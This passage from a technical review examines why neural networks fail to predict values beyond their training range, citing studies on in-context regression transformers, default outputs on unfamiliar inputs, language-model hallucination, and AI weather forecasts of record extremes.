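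Garg and colleagues then found that tripling the weights raised the error to 0.0278, while tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58. Both changes produce targets of the same sizes, so a limit on the size of answers cannot explain the difference. Most of these targets were also within the range covered in training. They were typically about 13 in size, and by a rough calculation training had included well over a million larger targets.

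*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse result from a harsher test. They trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with five unknown weights, then tested it on problems whose weights were ten times larger. Its squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸, but would have risen by a factor of only 100 if its relative accuracy had stayed the same. Ordinary gradient descent kept roughly the same precision on the same problems.

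*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) shows that a transformer could do least squares in principle. It constructs one that returns the least-squares estimate using linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax. Its experiments covered only new inputs from the training distribution. Transformers trained on this task may not learn least squares, however. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites a study in which they failed once the prompts changed, which least squares would not do.

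### Predictions that level off near 30

In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) trained more than 30 transformers from scratch on the simplest version of the task, lines of the form f(x) = ax + b. For some models, a, b and x were random numbers between −5 and 5, so the largest possible target was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30 and the smallest was −30.

They then tested their largest network of this kind on f(x) = 9x, a steeper line than any in training. The predictions followed the line until its value reached about 30, then stayed near 30 as the line kept rising. For negative values, they levelled off near −30. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher call these limits boundary values. When the correct values were further outside the range, as with f(x) = 40x + 40, the predictions became erratic but stayed between the limits.

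The prompt can contain all the information needed for a higher answer. With inputs up to 5, the examples of f(x) = 9x include values up to 45. A crude method can use these values by averaging the three nearest examples in the prompt. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher compared this method with a 12-layer transformer trained on normally distributed numbers with a standard deviation of 1. The transformer was more accurate on familiar functions. When the coefficients a and b were ten times larger, its mean squared error was 73.5, compared with 4.0 for the averaging method and 199 for always answering 0. An average cannot exceed the largest value in the prompt, but that limit rises with the function, whereas the transformer's limit came from its training.

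### Are the limits memorised?

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher conjecture that the networks memorise the largest and smallest values from training and use them as limits. A plateau near 30 fits this well. The networks trained on normally distributed numbers are a better test, because such numbers have no largest value and extreme targets are very rare. On f(x) = 10x, the outputs of a 12-layer network levelled off at about 13.7 and those of a 6-layer network at about 12.

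The paper says that the largest target in this training data is impossible to determine, but it can be estimated. Training used 500,000 steps with 64 prompts of 41 points, or about 1.31 billion targets. For large t, the chance that a target ax + b is above t is approximately

e^(0.5 − t) / √(2πt)

Multiplying by 1.31 billion gives the expected number of targets above any level.

| Level | Expected training targets above it |
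|---|---|
| 12 (limit of the 6-layer network) | 1,500 |
| 13.7 (limit of the 12-layer network) | 260 |
| 19.1 | 1 |

The largest target was therefore probably about 19 or 20, well above both limits. The two networks also had the same training distribution, so a memorised maximum should have been nearly the same for both.

The limits make more sense if very rare targets have too little effect on training. Suppose a network got everything right except that it never went above 13.7 or below −13.7. Its mean squared error would be less than one millionth. With a limit of 12, the error would be about four millionths. The first prediction in each prompt, made before the network has any examples, adds about 0.05 to the average, which training cannot reduce.

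The same reasoning fits the plateau near 30. With numbers between −5 and 5, few combinations give a value close to 30, so a network with limits at 29 and −29 would have an error of only about three millionths. On a plot, 29 would be hard to tell from 30. The three limits are readings from plots of a few functions, so the similarity of their errors could be a coincidence. But it suggests a weaker version of the loss argument, in which widening the output range would reduce the training loss by too little to matter.

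Later results are also evidence against the idea that the model memorises the largest and smallest targets. Naim, Bolte and Asher trained networks on lines ax + b, with a, b and x between −1 and 1, so targets could range from −2 to 2. In one version, the predictions settled at −0.389 for very large positive inputs and at 0.146 for very large negative ones. They also trained a transformer on functions of ten inputs. As one input grew in magnitude, the predictions settled at a level that depended on which input it was and on its sign, which a single stored maximum would not produce.

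### How much error comes from staying in range

Naim, Bolte and Asher trained a separate transformer on polynomials of each degree from 1 to 6, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. At test time they kept the inputs in this range but drew the coefficients from −σ to σ. The table shows the squared error divided by the average squared target, so a model that always outputs 0 would score 1.

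| Degree | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.00008 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

Doubling the coefficients made the degree-1 network's relative error about a thousand times larger. The relative error of least squares would not change, and neither would that of kernel ridge regression, which Naim, Bolte and Asher used as a comparison. Kernel ridge regression predicts a weighted sum of the values in the prompt, with weights that depend only on the inputs. If every value is ten times larger, so is the prediction, and the relative error stays the same even when the kernel is a poor match for the function.

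For lines, we can calculate how much of the transformer's error would come just from staying between −2 and 2, the limits of its training targets. The last column below, a calculation not in the paper, gives the error of a perfect regression whose answers are clipped to those limits. No predictor that stays in the range can do better on average, because clipping always gives the allowed value closest to the correct answer.

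| σ | Transformer | Always answering 0 | Perfect regression, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 4.0 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 11.1 | 3.47 |
| 10 | 27.1 | 44.4 | 26.0 |

The transformer's errors are close to those of the clipped regression. One would expect this from a network that regresses well and keeps its outputs within the range, although squared error alone cannot prove that the outputs stayed there. The predictions can't have been mostly erratic, because random values between −2 and 2 would give larger errors than always predicting 0.

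Clipping matches the measured errors less well in other cases. For degree 6, targets could reach 7, and clipping at 7 would leave an error of roughly 15 at σ = 10, but the transformer's error was 37.7. A target near 7 requires all seven coefficients and the input to be near their extremes at once, so training contained almost no such targets, and the network may have levelled off well below 7. For the 12-layer network with a limit of 13.7, clipping would leave an error of about 40 when a and b are ten times larger, but the actual error was 73.5. Erratic predictions far outside the range may account for some of the difference.

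The problem also occurs with the transformer with ten inputs, where the functions were small random ReLU networks rather than polynomials. When Naim, Bolte and Asher multiplied every target by 10 and left the inputs alone, the transformer's error rose from 0.23 to 0.79, on a scale where always answering 0 scores 1. The error was more sensitive to the range of the inputs, reaching 0.77 when that range was only three times as wide.

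In another test, they trained a network on lines with inputs from 0 to 1 and tested it on inputs from −1 to 0. Accuracy dropped sharply, even though the test inputs were no larger in magnitude than the training inputs. As with addition, unfamiliar inputs are enough to make a network fail.

### A wider range costs precision

The obvious remedy is to train on larger numbers. Naim, Bolte and Asher trained four networks on lines, each with a, b and x drawn from a wider range than the last. They tested all four with x from −1 to 1 and with a and b from −σ to σ. The table gives the mean squared error.

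| Training range | σ = 1 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.1 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| −100 to 100 | 2,218 | 2,472 | 2,093 |

When a network is trained on a wider range, it fails only at larger numbers but is less accurate on small ones. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher had already described this as a dilemma between precision and the ability to generalise. They also checked whether networks trained on wider ranges were less accurate because they saw too few small inputs. They trained one network on the range from −1 to 1 for 100,000 steps and another on −5 to 5 for 500,000 steps, so that both saw about the same number of inputs between −1 and 1, but the results hardly changed.

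One simple explanation is the loss function. Squared error depends on the absolute size of a miss, so a miss of 1 adds the same amount to the loss whether the target is 2 or 10,000. The network with the widest training range typically missed by about 47 at σ = 1. That is under 0.5% of its largest possible target, 10,100, but far too large when the correct answer lies between −2 and 2. The other three networks missed by between 0.1% and 0.4% of their largest possible targets, so all four were similarly precise relative to their training ranges. Because the widest-range network's targets were so much larger and more varied, Naim, Bolte and Asher do not treat its failure as a limit of the architecture.

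### Removing the final normalisation

In the first version of *Two in context learning tasks with complex functions*, Naim and Asher (2025) concluded that the limits on a transformer's output came from attention. They removed parts of the network one after another, and boundary values remained without the feedforward layers, without normalisation and without residual connections. Boundary values also appeared in networks with linear attention. Normalisation had been an obvious possible cause, because a final layer normalisation puts a hard bound on the output.

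In the latest version of their paper, Naim, Bolte and Asher compared networks that kept the final normalisation, networks that had it removed after training, and networks that never had it. Even without it, errors grew when the coefficients were larger than in training, so the hard bound can't be the only cause of the failure to generalise.

Naim, Bolte and Asher raised the bound by increasing the learned scale in the final normalisation, but this did not help either. The table gives the mean squared error on lines.

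| Final normalisation | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 27.1 |
| Scale doubled after training | 0.73 | 1.50 | 17.2 |
| Scale five times larger after training | 11.2 | 31.0 | 16.3 |
| Scale fixed at 2 throughout training | 0.000009 | 0.85 | 38.7 |

Raising the scale after training stretches all predictions, including those that were already correct. The network trained with the larger scale could produce larger outputs but had not learned to do so. It was as accurate as the original on familiar lines and less accurate on steeper ones.

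Naim, Bolte and Asher also built a network with neither attention nor normalisation. It summarises each example separately, averages the summaries and predicts from the average and the new input. Its error rose from 0.00007 at σ = 1 to 41.9 at σ = 10, close to the 44.4 it would get by always answering 0. So the failure does not require attention, although attention may still affect how a transformer fails.

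The step that turns each number into a vector may also contribute to the problem, since large numbers give vectors unlike any in training. Naim, Bolte and Asher tested this by dividing the values in each prompt by their own scale and multiplying the prediction back afterwards. This improved the results when the coefficients were far larger than in training but made them worse on familiar lines, where the error rose from 0.000009 to 0.10. A rescaled prompt contains the same numbers whatever σ is, so the error should grow only with σ², reaching about 10 at σ = 10 instead of 27. Unfamiliar vectors therefore explain part of the problem, but rescaling loses most of the network's precision.

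### Attention that narrows

Attention computes a score for each number in the prompt and uses softmax to turn the scores into weights. The scores come from products of the numbers' vectors, so larger numbers tend to produce larger differences between scores. Scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 73% and 27%, while scores of 10 and 0 give 99.995% and 0.005%. Naim, Bolte and Asher found that attention became more concentrated as the prompts moved away from the training distribution. This concentration is a problem for regression because a single example can't determine a line.

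They also analysed a single attention layer with no normalisation. As the new input x grows, the layer's output approaches

x·a + b

where a depends on the layer's weights and on the number of examples, but not on their values. In this layer, some attention heads put all their weight on x itself, and others put it on the largest or smallest number in the prompt. After (1, 9) and (2, 18), the output would therefore grow at the same rate as after (1, 2) and (2, 4), although the correct slopes are 9 and 2. A full transformer has many layers, so this shows only how attention can lose the information that regression needs.

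Narrow attention seems to accompany the failure without being its main cause, because spreading the attention out did not substantially reduce the error. When Naim, Bolte and Asher divided a trained network's attention scores by 2, its error on lines barely changed at σ = 5 and rose from 27.1 to 30.0 at σ = 10. Dividing by 20 raised it to 37.3. Training with flatter attention from the start gave an error of 30.4, and linear attention, which has no softmax to concentrate the weights, gave 29.7.

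### Building in the fitting rule

Naim, Bolte and Asher found one change to the architecture that did work, a hybrid in which a transformer receives only the inputs and turns each one into 16 features. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights, then fits the values in the prompt to those features. Because the values enter only through this fixed formula, making them ten times larger makes the prediction ten times larger.

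The hybrid was trained on lines with the same range of coefficients as the ordinary transformer. Its error at σ = 1 was 0.0007, higher than the transformer's, but at σ = 10 its error was only 0.08, compared with 27.1 for the transformer. Its accuracy beyond the target range came from its design, as it did for the addition units that Trask and colleagues and Madsen and Johansen tested.

This solution requires knowing in advance which fitting method suits the task, whereas the appeal of in-context learning is that the network infers this from the examples. Liu and colleagues tried a less restrictive approach, training networks made only of additions and multiplications to perform single steps of gradient descent. They avoided standard attention because they found that it multiplies numbers imprecisely. Repeating the learned step solved whole problems, and the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar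 targets was 10,000 times smaller than for the standard transformer. But the researchers chose the algorithm and supplied its steps as training targets, and did not get a network to learn it from problems and answers alone.

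## Do outputs stop at the edge of the range or return to its middle?

A network can stay inside its target range without any limit at the edge if it gives a default answer to unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) proposed this as a general pattern for networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They argue that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions move towards the optimal constant solution, which is the single answer that would give the lowest training loss if used for every input.

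### The best answer without the input

If a network gives the same answer to every input, its average squared error is lowest when that answer is the mean of the targets. Suppose the targets are 1000, 1200 and 2600. Always answering 1800, the midpoint of the range, gives an average squared error of about 547,000, while always answering 1600, the mean, gives about 507,000. The "middle" of the range is therefore the average target, which may differ from the midpoint. In the addition data, the mean and the midpoint are both 2000.

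The constant output that minimizes cross-entropy is the list of label frequencies. If a label with probability pᵢ is correct in a share qᵢ of the examples, the slopes derived earlier for its logit average out to pᵢ − qᵢ, which is zero when the probability equals the frequency. With 70 cats, 20 dogs and 10 horses, constant probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give an average loss of 0.80. Equal probabilities give 1.10, and probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.97.

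Kang and colleagues also used a Gaussian loss, for which the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The best constant is then the mean and standard deviation of all the targets, or about 2000 and 409 for the addition data.

A network that returns to the mean target stays in range without learning any limit. A digit-writing network that ignored the two numbers would also stay in range, but not necessarily near the middle. In Fujisawa and Kanai's task, it would start its answers with 1 or 2 about equally often and could write any digits after that, so the answers could fall anywhere from 1000 to 2999.

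### Tests on images and text

Kang and colleagues trained networks on seven sets of images and one of Amazon reviews, using cross-entropy, squared error or the Gaussian loss. They tested the networks on unfamiliar inputs, including noisy photographs, sketches of familiar objects, blurred faces, skin images from other countries and reviews by other users.

The unfamiliarity score comes from a small classifier trained to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. It is the average probability the classifier gave to new inputs being new, which is 0.5 if the classifier cannot tell the two apart and 1 if it always can. As the score rose, predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution for all three losses.

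With the Gaussian loss, the predicted standard deviation grew as the inputs became stranger. Outputs shrinking towards zero would not explain that growth, though they could explain why a classifier's probabilities become more even.

The evidence from text is weaker than the evidence from images because it comes from one dataset and the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified. Networks are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone may have brought the predictions closer to the label frequencies.

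The tests also provide little evidence about out-of-range answers, because they measured where predictions go when the input is hard to read but the correct answers are similar to those in training. Blurring a face, for example, does not change the person's age, and Kang and colleagues note that their distance measure is informative only when the datasets have similar labels.

### Why the default takes over

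Suppose a network's last step is

output = 2000 + 500h

where the constant 2000 is the bias, and the internal value h runs from −2 to 2 in training, so the outputs run from 1000 to 3000. If an unreadable input gives h = 0.1, the output is 2050. The bias supplies almost all of it.

Kang and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the product of the weights and the internal vector shrank in the later layers. The weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and the vectors of unfamiliar inputs pointed less in those directions. The researchers also calculated the network's output with an internal vector near the end set to zero, and it was close to the optimal constant solution. A bigger network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, behaved similarly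 when given sketches and artistic renditions.

The pattern also appeared in networks with layer normalisation. Layer normalisation stops a vector from shrinking, but a full-length vector still has little effect on the output if it is nearly perpendicular to the weights. A normalised network's output can therefore level off near a hard bound for one kind of input and stay near the bias for another.

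Kang and colleagues prove part of this for deep ReLU networks without biases, trained to separate two classes by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If such a network is sufficiently deep and wide, only one direction matters in each layer. When an unfamiliar input's internal vector has almost no component in that direction at even one layer, the final output is small. Kang and colleagues do not prove that unfamiliar inputs meet this condition, but they expect it because training never adjusted the network for those inputs.

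The theorem also applies only to inputs of length 1, which matters for numerical tasks. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by ten. A much larger input in a similar direction to the training inputs would therefore produce a larger output than any in training.

If the network has one bias at the end, that bias sets the default output. Training makes it proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the examples that the network separates least clearly, so it matches the optimal constant solution only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

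Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) had earlier explained a similar observation differently in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Before training, the internal vectors of all inputs lie close together. Each training step moves an input's vector by an amount that depends on the input's similarity to the training examples, as measured by the neural tangent kernel. The vectors of unfamiliar inputs therefore stay near the starting point. In their plots of a network trained on handwritten digits, the vectors for pictures of clothing stayed there while those for digits moved away. They too restrict the claim to inputs of limited size. Without normalisation, the kernel of a ReLU network grows with the size of the input, so the vector of a large enough input could move far.

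### When internal vectors grow

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. When they altered handwritten digits with an adversarial method, which changes an image to mislead the network, the predictions moved away from the label frequencies. They also added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, to photographs of faces. The network then predicted higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The internal vectors grew in both cases, so the exceptions still fit the proposed mechanism.

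Later studies disagree about how often unfamiliar images produce small vectors. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it pictures of house numbers. The vectors it produced for those pictures clustered near zero. They had reduced the vectors to two dimensions to plot them directly.

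Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied a range of ImageNet models and found that natural photographs of things outside ImageNet's categories often had larger internal vectors than familiar pictures did. Noise and plain-coloured images tended to have smaller ones. Müller and Hein suggest that earlier reports of small vectors came mostly from simple networks trained for an unusually long time.

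Müller and Hein's finding shows that unfamiliar inputs don't always produce small values, but it does not directly contradict Kang and colleagues. Müller and Hein measured the vector before the last layer's weights, while Kang and colleagues measured the product of that vector and the weights, which can be small even when the vector is long. One group also tested sketches of known objects, while the other tested photographs of unknown objects.

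The evidence is similarly mixed for models that read tables. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proves that its method for detecting harmful changes in the data works if the internal vectors of new inputs are nearly at right angles to those of familiar inputs. The paper checked this condition on ten benchmarks and none met it, although the effect that the proof relies on had the expected sign on nine. A result about extremely unfamiliar inputs may therefore not apply to the milder changes that usually occur in practice.

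### Making a classifier abstain

A designer can choose the loss so that the default answer is cautious. Kang and colleagues gave a network ten classes and an option to abstain. A correct choice earned 1 point, a wrong choice lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. They trained the network with squared error to predict the points for each option, and it chose the option with the highest prediction.

Without the input, each class is correct one time in ten, so its average reward is

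0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining is worth 0, so a network that returns to these averages will abstain. For a clear image, choosing a class that is correct with probability p is worth p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, which is positive only when p is above 0.8.

On four image datasets, the reward predictor abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while an ordinary classifier almost never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. Its rewards came fairly close to those of an ideal classifier that the researchers had calibrated on the unfamiliar images.

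The ordinary classifier was a weak baseline because it had no reason to abstain. If its probabilities also return to the label frequencies, a rule to abstain below 80% confidence would rely on the same effect, but Kang and colleagues did not test that rule without the extra calibration. They say that better methods of abstaining probably exist and that they aimed to show how the loss affects decisions on unfamiliar inputs.

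Other researchers build in a default output instead of relying on one to emerge. *TrustMix* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees a model will become less certain on unfamiliar inputs. It mixes the model's prediction with a fixed fallback, giving the fallback more weight as the input moves away from the training data, so that far enough away the output is the fallback.

### Blind guesses in language models

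Language models learn first from a large body of text (pretraining) and then from examples of a task (fine-tuning). Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, asked which default such a model returns to. They argue that it comes from the fine-tuning examples that fall outside what the model learned in pretraining. Because the model cannot easily connect those questions to their answers, as it can with familiar examples, it reduces the loss by learning a "blind guess" that suits all of them.

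Researchers trained two versions of Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. For the first version, the correct answers to the training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but half of the unfamiliar questions had the answer B and half had C. On new questions that the model knew little about, the first version's predictions moved towards equal probabilities for all four answers, and the second's moved towards half B and half C.

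An experiment with trivia questions tested whether a model's default answer depends on how often a label appears in training or on how familiar the labelled questions are. When the researchers labelled the unfamiliar questions "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. Another model was trained on equally many "I don't know" labels, but they were unrelated to familiarity, and so was its use of the phrase. Both models saw the same overall label frequencies, so those frequencies could not have set the default.

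The model's default on unfamiliar questions also followed the rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn points. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. The model guessed when abstaining lost 3 points, since guessing then scored better, and abstained when abstaining lost none.

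Kang, Wallace and colleagues then applied this to reward models, which score another model's text during training. A reward model that gives high scores to claims it cannot check will lead to more false claims in that text. They trained a reward model on text written by Llama 2 itself, so that the unfamiliar examples contained many errors and had mostly low scores. With this reward model, 64% of the claims in generated biographies were true, compared with 53% for a standard reward model and 47% for ordinary fine-tuning. For plots of books and films, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%.

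These experiments covered models fine-tuned for a single task. The account is clearest for questions that are completely unfamiliar to a model, but many real questions are partly familiar. A more recent study, *Stick to What You Know* (2026), matched fine-tuning data to the knowledge already in a model. One of its methods made the model much better at refusing unanswerable questions, including ones about invented concepts, but also made it refuse some answerable ones.

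### Larger inputs and less readable inputs

The output of the simple network, 2000 + 500h, can return to the middle of the range or move to its edge. If blur or noise brings h close to 0, the output returns to about 2000. If larger inputs raise h to 4, it reaches 4000.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that scaling has this effect on classifiers too. A ReLU classifier's logits also eventually change linearly as the input is scaled up. Suppose two logits are 0.3s and 0.1s, where s is the scale of the input. The first class has a probability of 55% at s = 1, 88% at s = 10 and 99.995% at s = 50. The prediction moves towards certainty rather than towards the label frequencies. The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, it does not directly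 apply to images, whose pixel values have a maximum.

The table compares the results from this section with the earlier ones on numerical inputs.

| Change to the input | Effect inside the network | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred faces | Smaller vectors | Towards the average |
| Sketches of known objects | Smaller vectors | Towards the label frequencies |
| Faces with impulse noise | Larger vectors | Towards higher ages |
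| Adversarial digits | Larger vectors | Away from the label frequencies |
| Larger numbers, ReLU units | Larger values | Usually beyond the range |
| Larger numbers, sigmoid units | Saturation | Level off, sometimes beyond the range |

Activity inside the network predicts the outcome better than whether the input is an image or a number. Both exceptions in images came with larger vectors, and numerical inputs can deactivate a network's units. Of the GELU networks Rocha and colleagues tested, only one had an output that did not grow on both sides, and all its input weights were positive. For large negative inputs, all its units gave values near zero, so the network's output returned to its bias.

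The evidence from transformers that do in-context regression is mixed. The transformers that levelled off near 30 had a mean target of 0, so they had not returned to the middle. The result is less clear for the ten-input transformer that Naim and colleagues tested. On a wider range of inputs, its error stayed close to that of always answering 0, which could suggest a return to the middle. But its predictions settled at different levels depending on which input grew, whereas a return to the optimal constant solution would give the same level each time.

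The division between larger and less readable inputs is therefore a reasonable summary, but no study has isolated the effect of this difference. The image and numerical experiments also used different networks and losses. Larger numbers often moved the correct answer outside the target range, whereas blur did not.

An experiment on a network that counts dots in pictures could separate these factors. Adding enough dots would raise the correct count above the largest training target, while blurring the picture would make it harder to read without changing the correct count. If the division is right, extra dots should push the network's estimates to the edge of the range or beyond, and blur should move them towards the average count.

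## Do models of the physical world fall short of record values?

An early physics study closely resembles one half of the dot-counting experiment. Ryczko, Mills and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional neural networks for atomistic systems*, trained networks to estimate the distance between two atoms from a picture that shows each atom as a small bright spot. The distances ran from 1 to 3 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). When the researchers left out one end of this range in training and then tested the networks on it, the networks returned values at the endpoints of the training range. The new pictures were as sharp as the old ones, so the outputs stayed at the edge instead of moving toward the middle.

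These networks used ReLU units and squared error, and the outputs of such networks usually continue in a straight line as their input values get larger. But moving two spots apart doesn't make any pixel brighter, which probably explains why these networks behaved differently.

Ryczko and colleagues also ran the gap test, which nobody seems to have tried on digit-writing networks. They left distances from 1.67 to 2.33 ångströms out of the training data. The networks still returned values inside the gap, though the average error was more than ten times larger. No training target lay in the gap either, so the loss argument cannot explain why the networks could predict values there but not beyond the range.

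### Two years of weather records

The largest test on real data comes from weather forecasting. An AI weather model takes the state of the atmosphere on a grid, predicts the state some hours later, and repeats this to forecast further ahead. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which solves the equations of atmospheric motion. For every land grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the training period of nearly all the models. Anything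 beyond these values in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These came from far fewer separate weather events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made), and all three AI models predicted wind better. But HRES had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The same was true in 2018, and across seasons and climate zones.

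The AI models' forecasts were mostly too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. HRES slightly underestimated heat and wind records, but by much less than the AI models did. Zhang and colleagues write that the AI models behave as if their predictions have an "implicit (soft) cap" at a certain local value.

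A cap would make forecast errors grow linearly with the margin by which a record is broken. If forecasts stopped exactly at the old record, they would be off by at least 1 °C when the record was broken by 1 °C, and by at least 3 °C when it was broken by 3 °C. With a soft cap, the error would grow more slowly.

### Local and global ranges

These records are local, but one network predicts the temperature everywhere. A spring day of 30 °C could break a record in northern Siberia but be ordinary in the Sahara. Most of these records therefore lie well inside the global target range, so a ceiling at the highest temperature in the training data could not explain the shortfall. The limit in the river-flow LSTMs was different because a single calculated maximum applied to every catchment.

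A limit that depends on place and season could explain it. The models receive information about location, so a network could learn that a certain part of Siberia never gets above a certain temperature in May. The local version of the loss argument is that predicting higher values there in May never helped reduce the training loss. This version has the same gap as the original when the weather pattern is new.

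The models could forecast values beyond the local record. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) revisited the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid, with records from 1979 to 2019. That period includes every year the 2020 version of GraphCast trained on. The table shows how often each model forecast a value beyond the local record.

| Source | Heat, 2 days ahead | Heat, 10 days ahead | Wind, 2 days ahead | Wind, 10 days ahead |
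|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 5,489 | 4,874 | 4,438 | 4,681 |
| GraphCast | 3,888 | 1,966 | 1,210 | 681 |
| Pangu-Weather | 4,728 | 4,100 | 1,344 | 1,452 |
| FuXi | 4,616 | 1,158 | 1,096 | 38 |

ERA5 contained 7,754 heat records and 2,676 wind records on this grid. The AI models forecast too few records, but they still forecast thousands of record temperatures. About 74% of the heat records that GraphCast predicted two days ahead occurred. The comparison used only readings at midnight and noon UTC, so the models' training data may have included some of these temperatures at other hours.

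### Choosing cases by their outcome

If forecasts are tested only on days that turned out to be extreme, a model that predicted record heat every day would look excellent. This problem is known as the forecaster's dilemma. To address it, Zhang and colleagues also reported errors on all days, where no model appeared to exaggerate extremes. They also measured how many of the forecast records occurred (precision) and how many of the actual records a model had forecast (recall). At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than each of the AI models. They then compared HRES with a version of GraphCast only on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not the record occurred. HRES was still more accurate, though this comparison used far fewer cases.

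These checks make it unlikely that HRES did better only because it forecasts too many extremes. They do not show that the AI models have a cap, because a growing shortfall can arise without one. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be 38, 40 or 42 °C with equal probability, and the record is 39 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, 40 °C.

- On days that break the record, the temperature is 40 or 42 °C, which averages 41 °C. The forecast is 1 °C too low on average.
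- On days that break the record by more than 2 °C, the temperature is 42 °C. The forecast is 2 °C too low.

The forecast is above the record and is the best possible under squared error, but it falls further short as the margin over the record grows. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove this for any ideal forecast of the mean. Their proof holds for a fixed forecast situation, while the measured curves mix many places and dates, so the proof does not show how much of the shortfall comes from averaging.

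Physical models also fall short of record values when their forecasts are averaged. ECMWF also runs an ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that HRES predicted higher temperatures than the ensemble's average in more than 80% of the cases of record heat in 2022, and had a much smaller error. A training range can't explain this difference, because the physical models weren't trained on past temperatures, but a cool bias in the ensemble may have contributed. Wessel and colleagues therefore argue that HRES, a single physical run, is not directly comparable with AI models trained to predict an average.

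Averaging should matter more at longer lead times, when the weather is less certain. Consistent with this, GraphCast and FuXi forecast far fewer records ten days ahead. The number of records Pangu-Weather forecast did not fall in the same way, so averaging doesn't describe every model equally well.

### What counts as the true weather

Averaging does not easily explain why HRES had its largest advantage at short lead times, when there is little uncertainty to average over. Some of that advantage came from the choice of reference data. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against its own analysis, the estimate of the weather from which each HRES forecast starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored all the models against one of these references and then against the other. The table shows the root mean square errors of two-day forecasts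 for the records in ERA5.

| Model | Heat, ERA5 (°C) | Heat, HRES analysis (°C) | Wind, ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, HRES analysis (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

On heat and cold records, each kind of model did better when compared with the data it resembles. The shortfall on wind records is better supported, because HRES had the smallest error against both references.

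Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather meant for daily forecasting, using the HRES analysis as the reference for all of them. HRES still did better on records, though that reference favours it. By their description, this version of GraphCast had received extra training on HRES analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year 2020. The records of 2020 were therefore among its training targets, and its forecasts still fell short of them. A limit at the edge of the training range cannot explain that shortfall, but averaging or the rarity of such values could.

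### Training without the strongest cyclones

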